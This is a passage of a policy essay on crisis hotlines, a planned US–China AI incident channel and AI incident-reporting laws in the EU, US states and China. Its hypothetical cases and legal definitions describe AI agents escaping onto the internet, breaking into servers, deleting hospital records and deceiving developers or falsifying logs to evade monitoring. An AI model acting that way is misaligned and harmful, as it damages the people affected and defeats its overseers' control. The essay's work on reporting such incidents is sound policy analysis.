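Regular use also makes a message less alarming. A president's call on a line reserved for emergencies is alarming whatever he says, so his staff may hesitate to place it. A duty officer who sends forms every week can send one more without anyone wondering what it means.

The best example is from 21 November 2024, when Russia fired a new type of intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Thirty minutes earlier, it had warned the United States through the nuclear risk reduction channel, even though the United States was arming Ukraine. The Kremlin's spokesman called this an "automatic notification" (Meduza, *Russia pre-notified Washington about missile strike on Dnipro*, 2024), and a Pentagon spokesperson confirmed the warning (Kyiv Independent, *Russia pre-notified US of 'Oreshnik' missile strike before attack on Dnipro*). American officers who saw a ballistic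 missile rising from Russia would already have been told about the launch.

This should not be given much weight, since Russia wanted the world to notice its new missile and lost little by announcing it. Politics has also affected routine messages. TIME reports that the American centre received over 1,000 Russian messages a year until Russia suspended New START in 2023, and that only occasional launch notices and daily contact between the two centres continued after that. The remaining notices protect Russia itself by making the United States less likely to misread a launch.

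### Calling Beijing

According to Lawfare, the two main publicly known US–China hotlines are a leaders' line from 1998 and a defence line from 2008. In 2015 the countries added video to the defence line and agreed on a cybercrime hotline, which they set up in 2016. Freeman and McFarland mention the cybercrime hotline but give no instance of anyone using it, so it provides no evidence on whether hotlines work.

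Their account of what happened in crises is discouraging. The last column of the table below is an interpretation, and the Chinese government gave a clear explanation only in the 2023 case.

| Crisis | What happened | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1999: NATO bombs the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by accident | President Jiang Zemin refuses President Bill Clinton's call for several days | Refusal |
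| 2001: a US spy plane and a Chinese fighter collide | The Chinese foreign ministry takes 12 hours to answer the US ambassador's call | Nobody authorised to talk, perhaps refusal |
| 2016: a Chinese ship seizes a US underwater drone | The ship acknowledges American radio messages, then ignores them | Nobody authorised, or refusal |
| 2020: China fears an attack before the US election | General Mark Milley gets through on the defence line and reassures his counterpart | None: the call worked |
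| 2022: House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visits Taiwan | Milley and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin cannot reach their counterparts | Probably refusal |
| February 2023: the US shoots down a Chinese balloon | China refuses Austin's call on the defence line | Refusal |

Technical failure, the problem the 1963 negotiators set out to solve, explains none of these cases. It is also the easiest cause to deal with, since engineers can add a second circuit and test it daily.

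The absence of an authorised person is harder to fix. Freeman and McFarland describe a system in which Chinese officials below the top have little power to decide, and risk being accused of foreign influence if they talk to another government on their own. They wait for the leadership to settle on a position, which can take days, and to Washington the delay looks like a snub. The 12-hour delay in 2001 may have been a deliberate message, or a ministry may have been trying to find out what it was allowed to say.

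Deliberate refusal is the best explanation for the balloon case. China's defence ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. Freeman and McFarland add that Chinese strategists see a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain leverage. They also say Beijing regards hotlines as seatbelts for speeding drivers, because hotlines make it safer for American forces to operate near China and so encourage them to do it more. On this view, answering quickly rewards the behaviour China wants to stop.

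### Is silence the whole explanation?

The claim that hotlines fail with China because silence is a political signal fits 1999 and 2023 well, but it fits 2020 less well. In 2020 Chinese leaders thought an American attack might be close, and they took Milley's call, in which he told them it wasn't. In 2023 Austin was the one who wanted reassurance. China seems to answer when it badly wants the information, so a line for warnings that both sides need could do better than the overall record suggests. One success is very thin evidence for this, though, and unofficial contacts had already told the Pentagon what worried Beijing.

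Optimists reply that regular, lower-level technical contacts last longer than calls between ministers. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, argue that US–China dialogues survive when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. Their model is the military maritime talks that the two countries agreed to in 1998, in which officers discuss unsafe encounters between their ships and aircraft.

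The talks have a mixed record. China suspended them in August 2022 over Pelosi's visit, and they did not resume until April 2024. The balloon crisis occurred during that gap, so narrow, technical contact was unavailable when the ministers' line also failed. Since then the two sides have met twice a year, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. In 2026 they met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai in November, Global Times reported, and a separate working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November.

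These meetings are a good sign for the relationship but weak evidence that a hotline would work in an emergency. Officers who review last year's near-collisions can build trust and improve the rules, but they don't have to answer a call within the hour. Freeman and McFarland point out that China has often agreed to new channels after a crisis and then left them unused in the next one. The evidence that routine lines keep working under pressure comes mainly from the American and Russian centres, whose governments had decades of practice and both feared an accidental war with each other. China has less practice, and Wu Riqiang, a Chinese scholar cited by Freeman and McFarland, says Beijing puts secrecy and its ability to retaliate ahead of reassurance.

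Still, better design could reduce some of the delay. Christian Ruhl, whose proposal Freeman and McFarland discuss, suggests a text line on which the receiving officer can confirm that a message has arrived without giving a formal reply. An officer allowed only to confirm receipt wouldn't have to guess at the leadership's position. In 2001, such a line might have shortened the 12 hours the American ambassador spent not knowing whether anyone was receiving his messages. It would not have helped Austin in 2023, because the Chinese ministry knew he was calling.

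## How would the US–China AI incident channel work?

So far the United States and China have only announced, on 25 September 2026, that they would set up a line for AI incidents. As of early December, neither government appears to have published who would answer it, what would justify using it or whether anyone has tested it. The best guide to how it could work is a design from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. Under this design, civilian officials and technical staff would exchange routine notices, so that the line is already in use when something goes wrong.

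### How the idea became an agreement

Ruhl (2024) proposed such a line in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, about three weeks after the Geneva talks of May 2024. He gives two examples of when it would help. In the first, an autonomous American military system malfunctions in the South China Sea, and the US military wants its Chinese counterpart to know that the system's actions are unintended. In the second, China learns that an advanced AI from a developer in a third country is behaving strangely, accumulating resources on the world's stock markets and trying to get into systems linked to critical infrastructure. China calls Washington, and the two governments may have only minutes to act. The line would therefore be useful even when neither side is at fault.

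Ruhl would accept either a new line or an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on the existing hotlines. He also suggests an AI version of the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. Under the AI version, each country could announce major training runs (the long computations that produce a new model) and deployments of new military systems that use AI. This would be a major commitment for two competing governments, and nothing they have announced since goes that far.

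The idea came up again in May 2026, shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing. The Los Angeles Times reported that a senior American official had told reporters the White House wanted a channel, but that its form and formality were "yet to be determined". Aalok Mehta, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center, told the newspaper there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI.

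The two governments described the result of the Beijing summit differently, and neither account included a promise of an incident line. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent talked about a "protocol" to keep powerful models from spreading to non-state actors and expected discussions to start within four to eight weeks, according to Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*.

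By September the line was back on the agenda. Before the Washington summit, Bessent said the two sides had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks such as uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to the Arabic news site Arab48 (2026). Trump was less eager, writing that SI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). On 25 September Kelly and colleagues reported that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, but the White House published its announcement late that night.

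### Two names for one dialogue

The American text is the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which also covers trade, drugs and pandas. China's State Council published its own version on 26 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the relevant lines from both.

| | White House | China's State Council |
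|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agree on their "establishment" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
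| The line | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The dialogue is a series of meetings, while the channel is a separate arrangement for messages that can't wait for the next meeting. A government could hold good meetings and still have nobody on duty overnight to receive an urgent message.

The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text doesn't use it. The difference is mostly cosmetic, but it could cause trouble if the term appeared in the channel's operating rules. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at almost everything. A duty officer who read the word that way could decide that an AI agent deleting hospital records was too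 ordinary to report.

Neither announcement defines an incident. Arab48 noted that the White House had not said how the channel would work, which agencies would run it or what kinds of incident would justify using it.

### What has happened since September

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. The coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shi and Liu (2026), in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, reported him as saying that the countries were "currently establishing" the dialogue, although the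 White House had called it established more than six weeks earlier.

The exchange due by November took place if a conversation between presidents counts, since Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The exchange may instead have been supposed to be a working session of the new dialogue, with named officials and an agenda, but neither government appears to have announced one.

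Trump said at a press conference the next day that he and Xi had agreed to create some joint guardrails, which TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* translates as safety mechanisms. He may have meant the incident channel, something new, or the understanding on human involvement in military decisions that AsiaOne reported Bessent described the same day. He probably did not mean international rules, since he had just rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

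The presidents' next opportunity to discuss the channel is the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December, where they plan to meet for the fourth time since May, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Says He Doesn't Expect Putin To Attend Florida G20 Summit* (2026). That article was published on 4 December, before the summit, so any outcome on the channel was not yet known.

The delay is not unusual for these two governments. They chartered a joint Board of Trade in May 2026 and put it into operation in September, according to the copy of the White House fact sheet in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). At the same pace, the incident channel would start work in late January 2027. Trade officials had an easier job, though, because basic terms such as "tariff" were already defined.

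Some of the silence could also be deliberate. Governments have good reasons not to publish a duty officer's phone number, and officials may already have exchanged contacts privately. Keeping the reporting threshold secret would make much less sense, because companies need to know which incidents to report. A successful test call would be easy to announce and would make both sides look a little better, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that there hasn't been one, and the public evidence shows only that the channel has been *endorsed*.

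### What IAPS proposes

IAPS has described its design in two pieces. Godek and Elmgren propose a standing US–China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue, or AIRID, which would do four jobs:

- Develop shared definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents.
- Exchange routine information about risks, incidents and each country's domestic rules.
- Set up procedures for notifying the other side of an incident.
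- Consult after an incident and review what happened.

Only the channel's notification procedures amount to a hotline. Its other three jobs are meant to make the hotline usable. Shared definitions help an official decide whether to send a message (*c* in the seven stages of delay). Routine exchanges keep the contacts current, and a review after one incident should make the next message easier to check (*e*).

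Each government would appoint a representative to lead a coordinating group, which would run the dialogue. Subgroups under it would include technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists, and would cover both military and civilian matters. Godek and Elmgren propose introducing the arrangement in phases and take its format from the military maritime talks.

The existing defence channels would still handle military AI in the physical world, such as drones and ships, but the two governments would have to adapt them a good deal. Elmgren and Koh point out that a call on the defence telephone line requires 48 hours' notice. An officer using it to explain a stray drone would get through two days later, by which time the other side would probably have drawn its own conclusions.

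Elmgren and Koh also suggest who could run the civilian channel. They present this as one option among several, and call their recommendations provisional.

| Role | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic lead | State Department | Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
| Technical support | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) |

The State Department already hosts the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, so it has experience staffing a line around the clock. CAISI is the US government's main contact with frontier developers and has agreements to test major laboratories' models before release. The American half of the channel could become an AI Risk Reduction Center with a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry is the natural counterpart but lacks technical expertise.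 Elmgren and Koh also consider letting the CAC lead, which would connect the Americans directly to people who understand their messages. The CAC is China's leading AI regulator, oversees security assessments of models before release and is close to the political leadership.

The proposed channel would be bilateral, voluntary and civilian, and the two sides would exchange messages on it regularly between emergencies. Officials would use it to share technical facts, not to assign blame, trade intelligence or argue about AI policy. A three-tier framework would govern when and how they use it. Officials would handle clearly hostile acts that they can trace to a state elsewhere.

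Their definition of an incident covers sudden events in which an AI system malfunctions, falls into the wrong hands or behaves unexpectedly, and so endangers life or property in a way that needs "an urgent large-scale response". It excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse at its job. Because the definition says "endangers", officials could send a warning before any harm occurs. "Large-scale" is vaguer. The two governments might disagree about whether an event that leaves three hospitals without patient files qualifies, and the shared definitions would have to settle such disagreements.

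### One message, from a company to the hospitals

Suppose the billing company in the hospital case is American and the hospitals are Chinese. IAPS has not published a worked example like this, but under its preferred division of labour a warning would travel roughly as follows.

1. An engineer at the company sees in the logs that the agent has entered a hospital server and is deleting files. She shuts the agent down, and the company tells CAISI.
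2. CAISI's technicians check the logs, decide that the event meets the definition and pass a short notice to the State Department.
3. A State Department duty officer sends the notice to the Chinese foreign ministry, where an officer confirms receipt.
4. The foreign ministry passes it to the CAC.
5. The CAC compares the notice with the hospitals' own records, asks CAISI any questions it has and tells the hospitals what happened.

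The agent has already stopped when the company sends the message, but the message is still useful. The hospitals' technicians believe an attacker may be inside their network. They may keep every system offline while they search, and officials in Beijing may be wondering whom to punish. The message gives the time the agent entered, the address it came from, the account it used, what it deleted and when it stopped. The technicians can check these details against their own logs and start restoring files.

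The two sides would need a form for such a notice. Elmgren and Koh suggest building one from existing frameworks for describing AI incidents, including the OECD's. A good form would be short, since its main purpose is to spare a tired official from deciding at night what to say to a rival power.

The first step may be the weakest. CAISI's agreements are with the companies that develop frontier models, but the billing company probably rents its model from one of them. Its managers may never have heard of CAISI. They might instead call a lawyer, the police or the model's developer, which would add a handover.

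Even without detours, there are five handovers: company to CAISI, CAISI to the State Department, State Department to foreign ministry, foreign ministry to CAC, and CAC to hospitals. Suppose each has a 90% chance of happening the same night, independently of the others. The percentage is invented. The chance that the warning reaches the hospitals that night is

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

Now suppose that the two governments build a perfect line between their ministries, so that the middle handover never fails. The chance rises to

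0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

A perfect line between Washington and Beijing would be a major diplomatic achievement but only a modest improvement to the channel. The other four handovers each take place within one country, so the two governments can improve them without an agreement. Letting the CAC receive messages directly would remove a handover and help about as much as a perfect line.

### What should trigger a message?

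Three experts who spoke to VOA described different kinds of incident that the channel might handle. Paul Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She adds that both leaders should hear quickly about any incident that affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

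These remarks would lead to quite different behaviour, but the people who made them weren't drafting a treaty, so it would be unfair to treat the remarks as finished rules.

Triolo's trigger would produce the earliest warnings. In the hospital case, it applies as soon as the agent uses the stolen password, before it deletes anything. It also fits what has gone wrong in 2026. VOA cites the nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and an OpenAI agent that, according to Australia, breached a government health data portal. If the portal had been Chinese, Triolo's rule would have called for a message. The drawback is the number of messages, since an agent that gets past a login page and then leaves would also count.

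Chan's trigger would produce fewer messages, and each would be easier to justify to a minister, but they would come later. The company running the agent can't see the ambulances turning away, so it may not know it has caused serious harm until the hospitals are in the news. The theft of a model might not count until somebody used it.

Sisson's categories help decide who should handle a message, but an official often won't know the category at the start. The hospitals, for example, want to find out whether the deletions are an accident or an attack. Her categories also include deliberate attacks, which go beyond the IAPS design if the attacker is a state.

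The three ideas work better together. Unauthorised access could prompt a routine notice between technicians, serious harm could bring in senior officials, and a threat to nuclear command could go straight to the presidents. This would give technicians early warnings without involving the presidents in minor incidents.

US and Chinese priorities for the first discussions partly overlap. Bessent named uncontrolled agents and attacks by non-state groups. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at a leading Chinese university, puts misuse by non-state actors first because it sees this as the clearest opportunity for early cooperation, and it suggests starting with AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. Either government can ask for help against criminals without losing face, but reporting a runaway agent will be much harder because it means admitting a failure of its own.

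### Would a warning give away secrets?

Triolo told VOA that the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. A detailed account of how an American AI agent escaped could show Chinese engineers what American models can do. Competition between the two countries makes this a greater concern. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said at a panel that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

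IAPS responds that messages should be narrow. The hospitals don't need the model's weights, training method or name to restore their files. This approach works well when the agent used an old password, but less well if it got in through a software flaw that nobody knew about. Describing the flaw would help the hospitals fix it, but would also give China a way into every other system that has it. The Americans could first tell the hospitals to disconnect the affected servers, then explain the flaw after the software's maker has repaired it. The hospitals would be offline for longer, though they would know why.

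### Could either side believe the message?

Some false reports are honest mistakes. For example, a company might report that its AI agent entered a Chinese hospital's network, then find that it only reached a test server. If the channel is used often, the sender can simply correct the report the next morning. The United States did something similar on the Moscow hotline in 1967, after it learned that Israel had attacked the USS *Liberty*.

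A more serious problem is that a government that had ordered an attack could lie over the channel and call it a malfunction. A Tsinghua scholar whose views appear in AI Safety China warns of the reverse case, in which governments misread malfunctioning AI systems as deliberate attacks. She includes communication mechanisms for AI incidents among the narrow areas where she considers cooperation realistic.

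Technical details let the hospitals check part of the notice. If it gives 02:10 as the time the agent stopped and a single address as its source, they can check whether the deletions stopped then and whether anything came from elsewhere. This would expose a clumsy liar, but a careful one could pass by copying the files it wanted before stopping the attack on time. The IAPS design avoids the question of intent by keeping blame off the channel, which is sensible because no form could settle it. The hospitals can use the channel to learn what happened on their servers, but leaders will still have to decide whether they believe the explanation.

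### Who owns it?

Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side in the earlier Geneva talks, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department envoy's position survived the change of US administration.

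According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Chinese delegation saw the talks partly as a way to stabilise the relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while the American delegation saw them as a specialised forum for managing risks. A foreign ministry that mainly wants to improve relations may be very reluctant to send an awkward incident report.

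In 2026 the Treasury Secretary has been the most prominent American official speaking about the channel, though the Treasury Department has no obvious role in the IAPS design. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also restricts China's access to advanced chips, so a Chinese official could receive a cooperative technical notice and an export ban from the same department in one week.

Elmgren and Koh propose giving the channel formal recognition, sustained funding and provisions for renewal so that it is less likely to be neglected. Their most practical suggestion is probably to build on the State Department's experience with nuclear notices. Those notices have continued under several presidents because sending them is a routine part of someone's job, whereas the Geneva talks depended on a few appointees who left.

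### Would China demand something in return?

Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that China has sought concessions for joining earlier arrangements with the United States, but argue that neither side will bargain over a channel that both believe they need. They see signs that China wants one. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, and Xi has recently drawn attention to "technological loss of control".

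The Shenzhen summit was a small test of this argument. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that three days before the summit, the Commerce Department tightened controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. China threatened countermeasures but still promised more cooperation on AI. Promising cooperation is easy, so a better test will be whether Chinese officials keep attending technical meetings after the next round of controls. Ruhl thinks China's habit of ignoring hotlines is a reason to work harder on a shared culture of using them. That is a fair aspiration, but it doesn't provide a way to make Beijing answer a call.

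### What if the company never reports?

The announcements of September 2026 bind nobody outside the two governments, and private companies run most of the systems that could cause an incident.

Triolo would start with domestic reporting, whereas Elmgren and Koh (IAPS) would start building the channel now because waiting could take too long. They admit that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries and that poor visibility could cause confusion. Their case is persuasive as long as nobody assumes the channel will reliably warn of incidents. Officials can agree on a notification form, exchange contact names and practise with invented incidents while legislators debate reporting rules.

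Having industry representatives in the AIRID subgroups would help the largest developers report incidents, since they would at least know whom to call. It would do little for reporting by the billing company, which is not represented in any subgroup and whose lawyers may advise it to say nothing. That company will report reliably only if its own government requires it to.

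## Who must report an AI incident to a government, and how fast?

Every international warning depends on someone inside a country reporting the incident first. California and the EU already require developers of the most capable AI models to report serious incidents, and New York and Illinois will do so from 1 January 2027. The deadlines, which range from 24 hours to 15 days, matter less than they seem to because the American laws mostly apply only after somebody has died or been injured, and the countdown starts only when the company learns of the incident. Outside the EU's internal system, no agency that receives a report has to pass it to another country.

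### The rules side by side

The three American state laws are close copies of each other. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that all three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They require its developer to report any "critical safety incident", which New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines as one of four events:

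- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" becomes reality and causes harm. The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception doesn't count.

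The EU's AI Act contains two separate duties to report incidents. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, meaning AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring and border control, or built into certain regulated products. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the frontier models. Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets specific deadlines for companies that sign it. Companies may also show compliance with the Act in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

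In September 2025, the CAC, China's leading AI regulator, issued rules that require network operators to report incidents affecting their networks, whether or not AI is involved.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system to a national authority or the EU's AI Office | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread breach | 2 August 2026 on paper; 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 in practice |
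| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a systemic-risk model to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The same serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Signatories to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The same, with a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | As Article 55 |
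| California SB 53 | Frontier developer to the Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developer to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developer to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
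| China's incident-reporting measures | Network operator to the police and its sector's regulator, or to the CAC's provincial office | Cybersecurity incident in the top three of four severity levels | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most other operators | 1 November 2025 |

In all three American states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury from a critical safety incident must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

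Illinois's incident-reporting duty probably starts in 2027, though the date is slightly uncertain. Latham & Watkins reads the law as taking effect in 2027, with only some duties delayed until 2028. This fits the text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* better than a 2028 start for every duty, because the January 2028 date appears in the sections on safety frameworks and audits, and the section on incidents has no later date of its own. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), however, can be read as starting every duty in January 2028.

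The New York and Illinois laws require every frontier developer to report incidents, but only large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, can be fined for failing to do so. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

### How the EU postponed a duty without mentioning it

When the European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 of the AI Act in September 2025, it expected the duty to report serious incidents to apply from August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

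Since 2 August 2026, Article 73 has required providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) kept that date but postponed the sections that define high-risk systems and set requirements for them, to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In practice, the reporting duty therefore applies to almost nothing until December 2027.

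Some systems may escape the duty for longer. The Omnibus covers high-risk systems already on the market before those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 might never come under the duty if its design stays largely the same. Providers of systems intended for public authorities are an exception and have until August 2030 to comply.

The Omnibus left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged. The Act's rules for these models matter more for AI emergencies than the rest of the Act, since a runaway frontier model is more likely than a faulty hiring tool to need several governments' attention.

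### An unreleased model breaks into outside computers

Suppose a developer in California is testing an unreleased frontier model on its own machines. The model finds a way onto the internet and uses a stolen password to enter the servers of a research institute in Japan. Engineers notice and shut the model down. As far as anyone knows, nobody has been harmed. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 did something similar.

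SB 53 usually doesn't require a company to report such an event, though most people would probably expect it to. Nobody has died or been injured, and the damage is far below $1 billion, so deception is the only remaining ground for a report. A model that simply found an open connection and used it did not deceive anyone. Falsifying its activity log to hide the connection would be deception, but the company would still have to conclude that this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The deception also wouldn't count if the engineers had designed the test to see whether the model would deceive them, even though the servers in Japan were real.

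The 24-hour rule doesn't help, because it covers only events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so the same is true there. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* criticises the California law's threshold of fifty deaths or a billion dollars as high, and says it is unclear what would happen after a company files a report.

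California might still learn about the break-in by other routes. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York and Illinois also require these summaries, by default every three months. The Japanese institute could also file a report, since California's reporting system is open to the public, but it would first have to discover that the intruder was an AI model from California.

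The EU's code of practice comes closest to covering the case. It gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, and names cyberattacks as an example. But the AI Act applies to companies that place models on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and the developer could argue that an unreleased model isn't on the market. That argument would be weaker for a new version of a model already on sale in Europe.

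China's measures would not apply to servers in Japan. If the servers belonged to a Chinese hospital and the damage were serious enough, the hospital, as the victim, would have to report the damage within hours. It would describe a cyberattack, because that is all its staff could see. Someone in government would still have to connect that report with one from the developer, who knows the cause and must report under the AI laws.

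The billing company from the hospital case would have no duty under any of the AI laws, because it isn't a frontier developer and clearing duplicate bills is unlikely to count as a high-risk use. The model's developer might have to report, if it heard about the deleted files. To make developers more likely to hear about such problems, the code of practice requires its signatories to watch media reports and incident databases, and to give users and other outsiders a clear way to report problems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

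### When does the clock start?

Now suppose that the model enters a hospital's network instead and shuts down equipment, and a patient dies. A loss of control has caused a death, so all three state laws apply, and so does the code of practice if the model is on the EU market. The developer learns the facts gradually:

- Day 0: The patient dies.
- Day 6: The hospital traces the intrusion to the developer's machines and calls the company, which confirms that its model was involved.
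- Day 8: The logs give engineers good reason to believe that the model was out of control and caused the death.
- Day 14: The company's lawyers formally determine that this was a critical safety incident.

| Rule | The clock starts | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois: 72 hours from reasonable belief | Day 8 | Day 11 |
| New York: 72 hours from reasonable belief or determination | Day 8 or 14 | Day 11 or 17 |
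| EU code of practice: 10 days from awareness of the model's involvement | Day 6 | Day 16 |
| California: 15 days from discovery | Day 6, 8 or 14 | Day 21, 23 or 29 |

In the reporting section of California's law, reproduced by Counsel Stack, the 15-day period runs from "discovering the critical safety incident". California's range is wide because a company can discover a death, its model's part in the death and the legal category of the event on different days. An analysis by a committee of the California State Assembly instead counted the 15 days from the incident itself, which would make the report due on day 15.

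New York changed when its 72-hour reporting period starts. Under Governor Kathy Hochul's memo on signing the first version of the law in December 2025, the period began when a company determined that an incident had occurred, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A company could have delayed its report by not reaching a conclusion. The amended law, which she signed in March 2026 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), adds a second starting point, when the company learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The law joins the two with "or". If companies could pick the later one, the addition would achieve nothing, so day 11 is the more sensible reading.

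Under Article 73, a provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must also report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, even if it is still investigating. This is a good design because a slow investigation can't delay the report indefinitely. In some cases the 15 days run from when the *deployer*, the organisation using the system, becomes aware, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*. The code of practice also requires signatories to report even if they only reasonably suspect that their model seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

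None of these clocks starts at the event itself, and it would be hard to punish a company for failing to report something it didn't know about. But this makes the headline deadlines misleading. Imagine that one company reviews its logs every 30 days and has 72 hours to report, while another reviews them daily and has 15 days. If incidents happen at random times and each company uses all the time it has, the average delay from incident to report is

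30/2 + 3 = 18 days for the company with the 72-hour deadline

1/2 + 15 = 15.5 days for the company with the 15-day deadline

The company under the stricter law reports later because it takes so much longer to discover the incident. Legislators who want earlier warnings could gain more by requiring companies to monitor their systems than by cutting another day off the deadline.

### Would faster reports just be wrong?

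Companies usually object that short deadlines would make them report before they understood what had happened. A developer might blame its model for a break-in and learn a week later that a human had used a stolen account. Its engineers would be filling in forms when they should be containing the damage, and the agency would receive many false alarms. The objection is stronger when reports may cross borders, because a government that wrongly blames an American model for an attack on a hospital will find it awkward to retract the accusation.

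The usual reply is staged reporting, in which the company sends a short first notice and corrects it later. All the laws in the table allow some version of this. Article 73 lets a provider file an incomplete first report and complete it later, as Taylor Wessing (2025) explains. Signatories of the code of practice update their first report every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. The three American states accept amended reports, and China's measures let an operator send the basic facts first if it doesn't yet know the cause.

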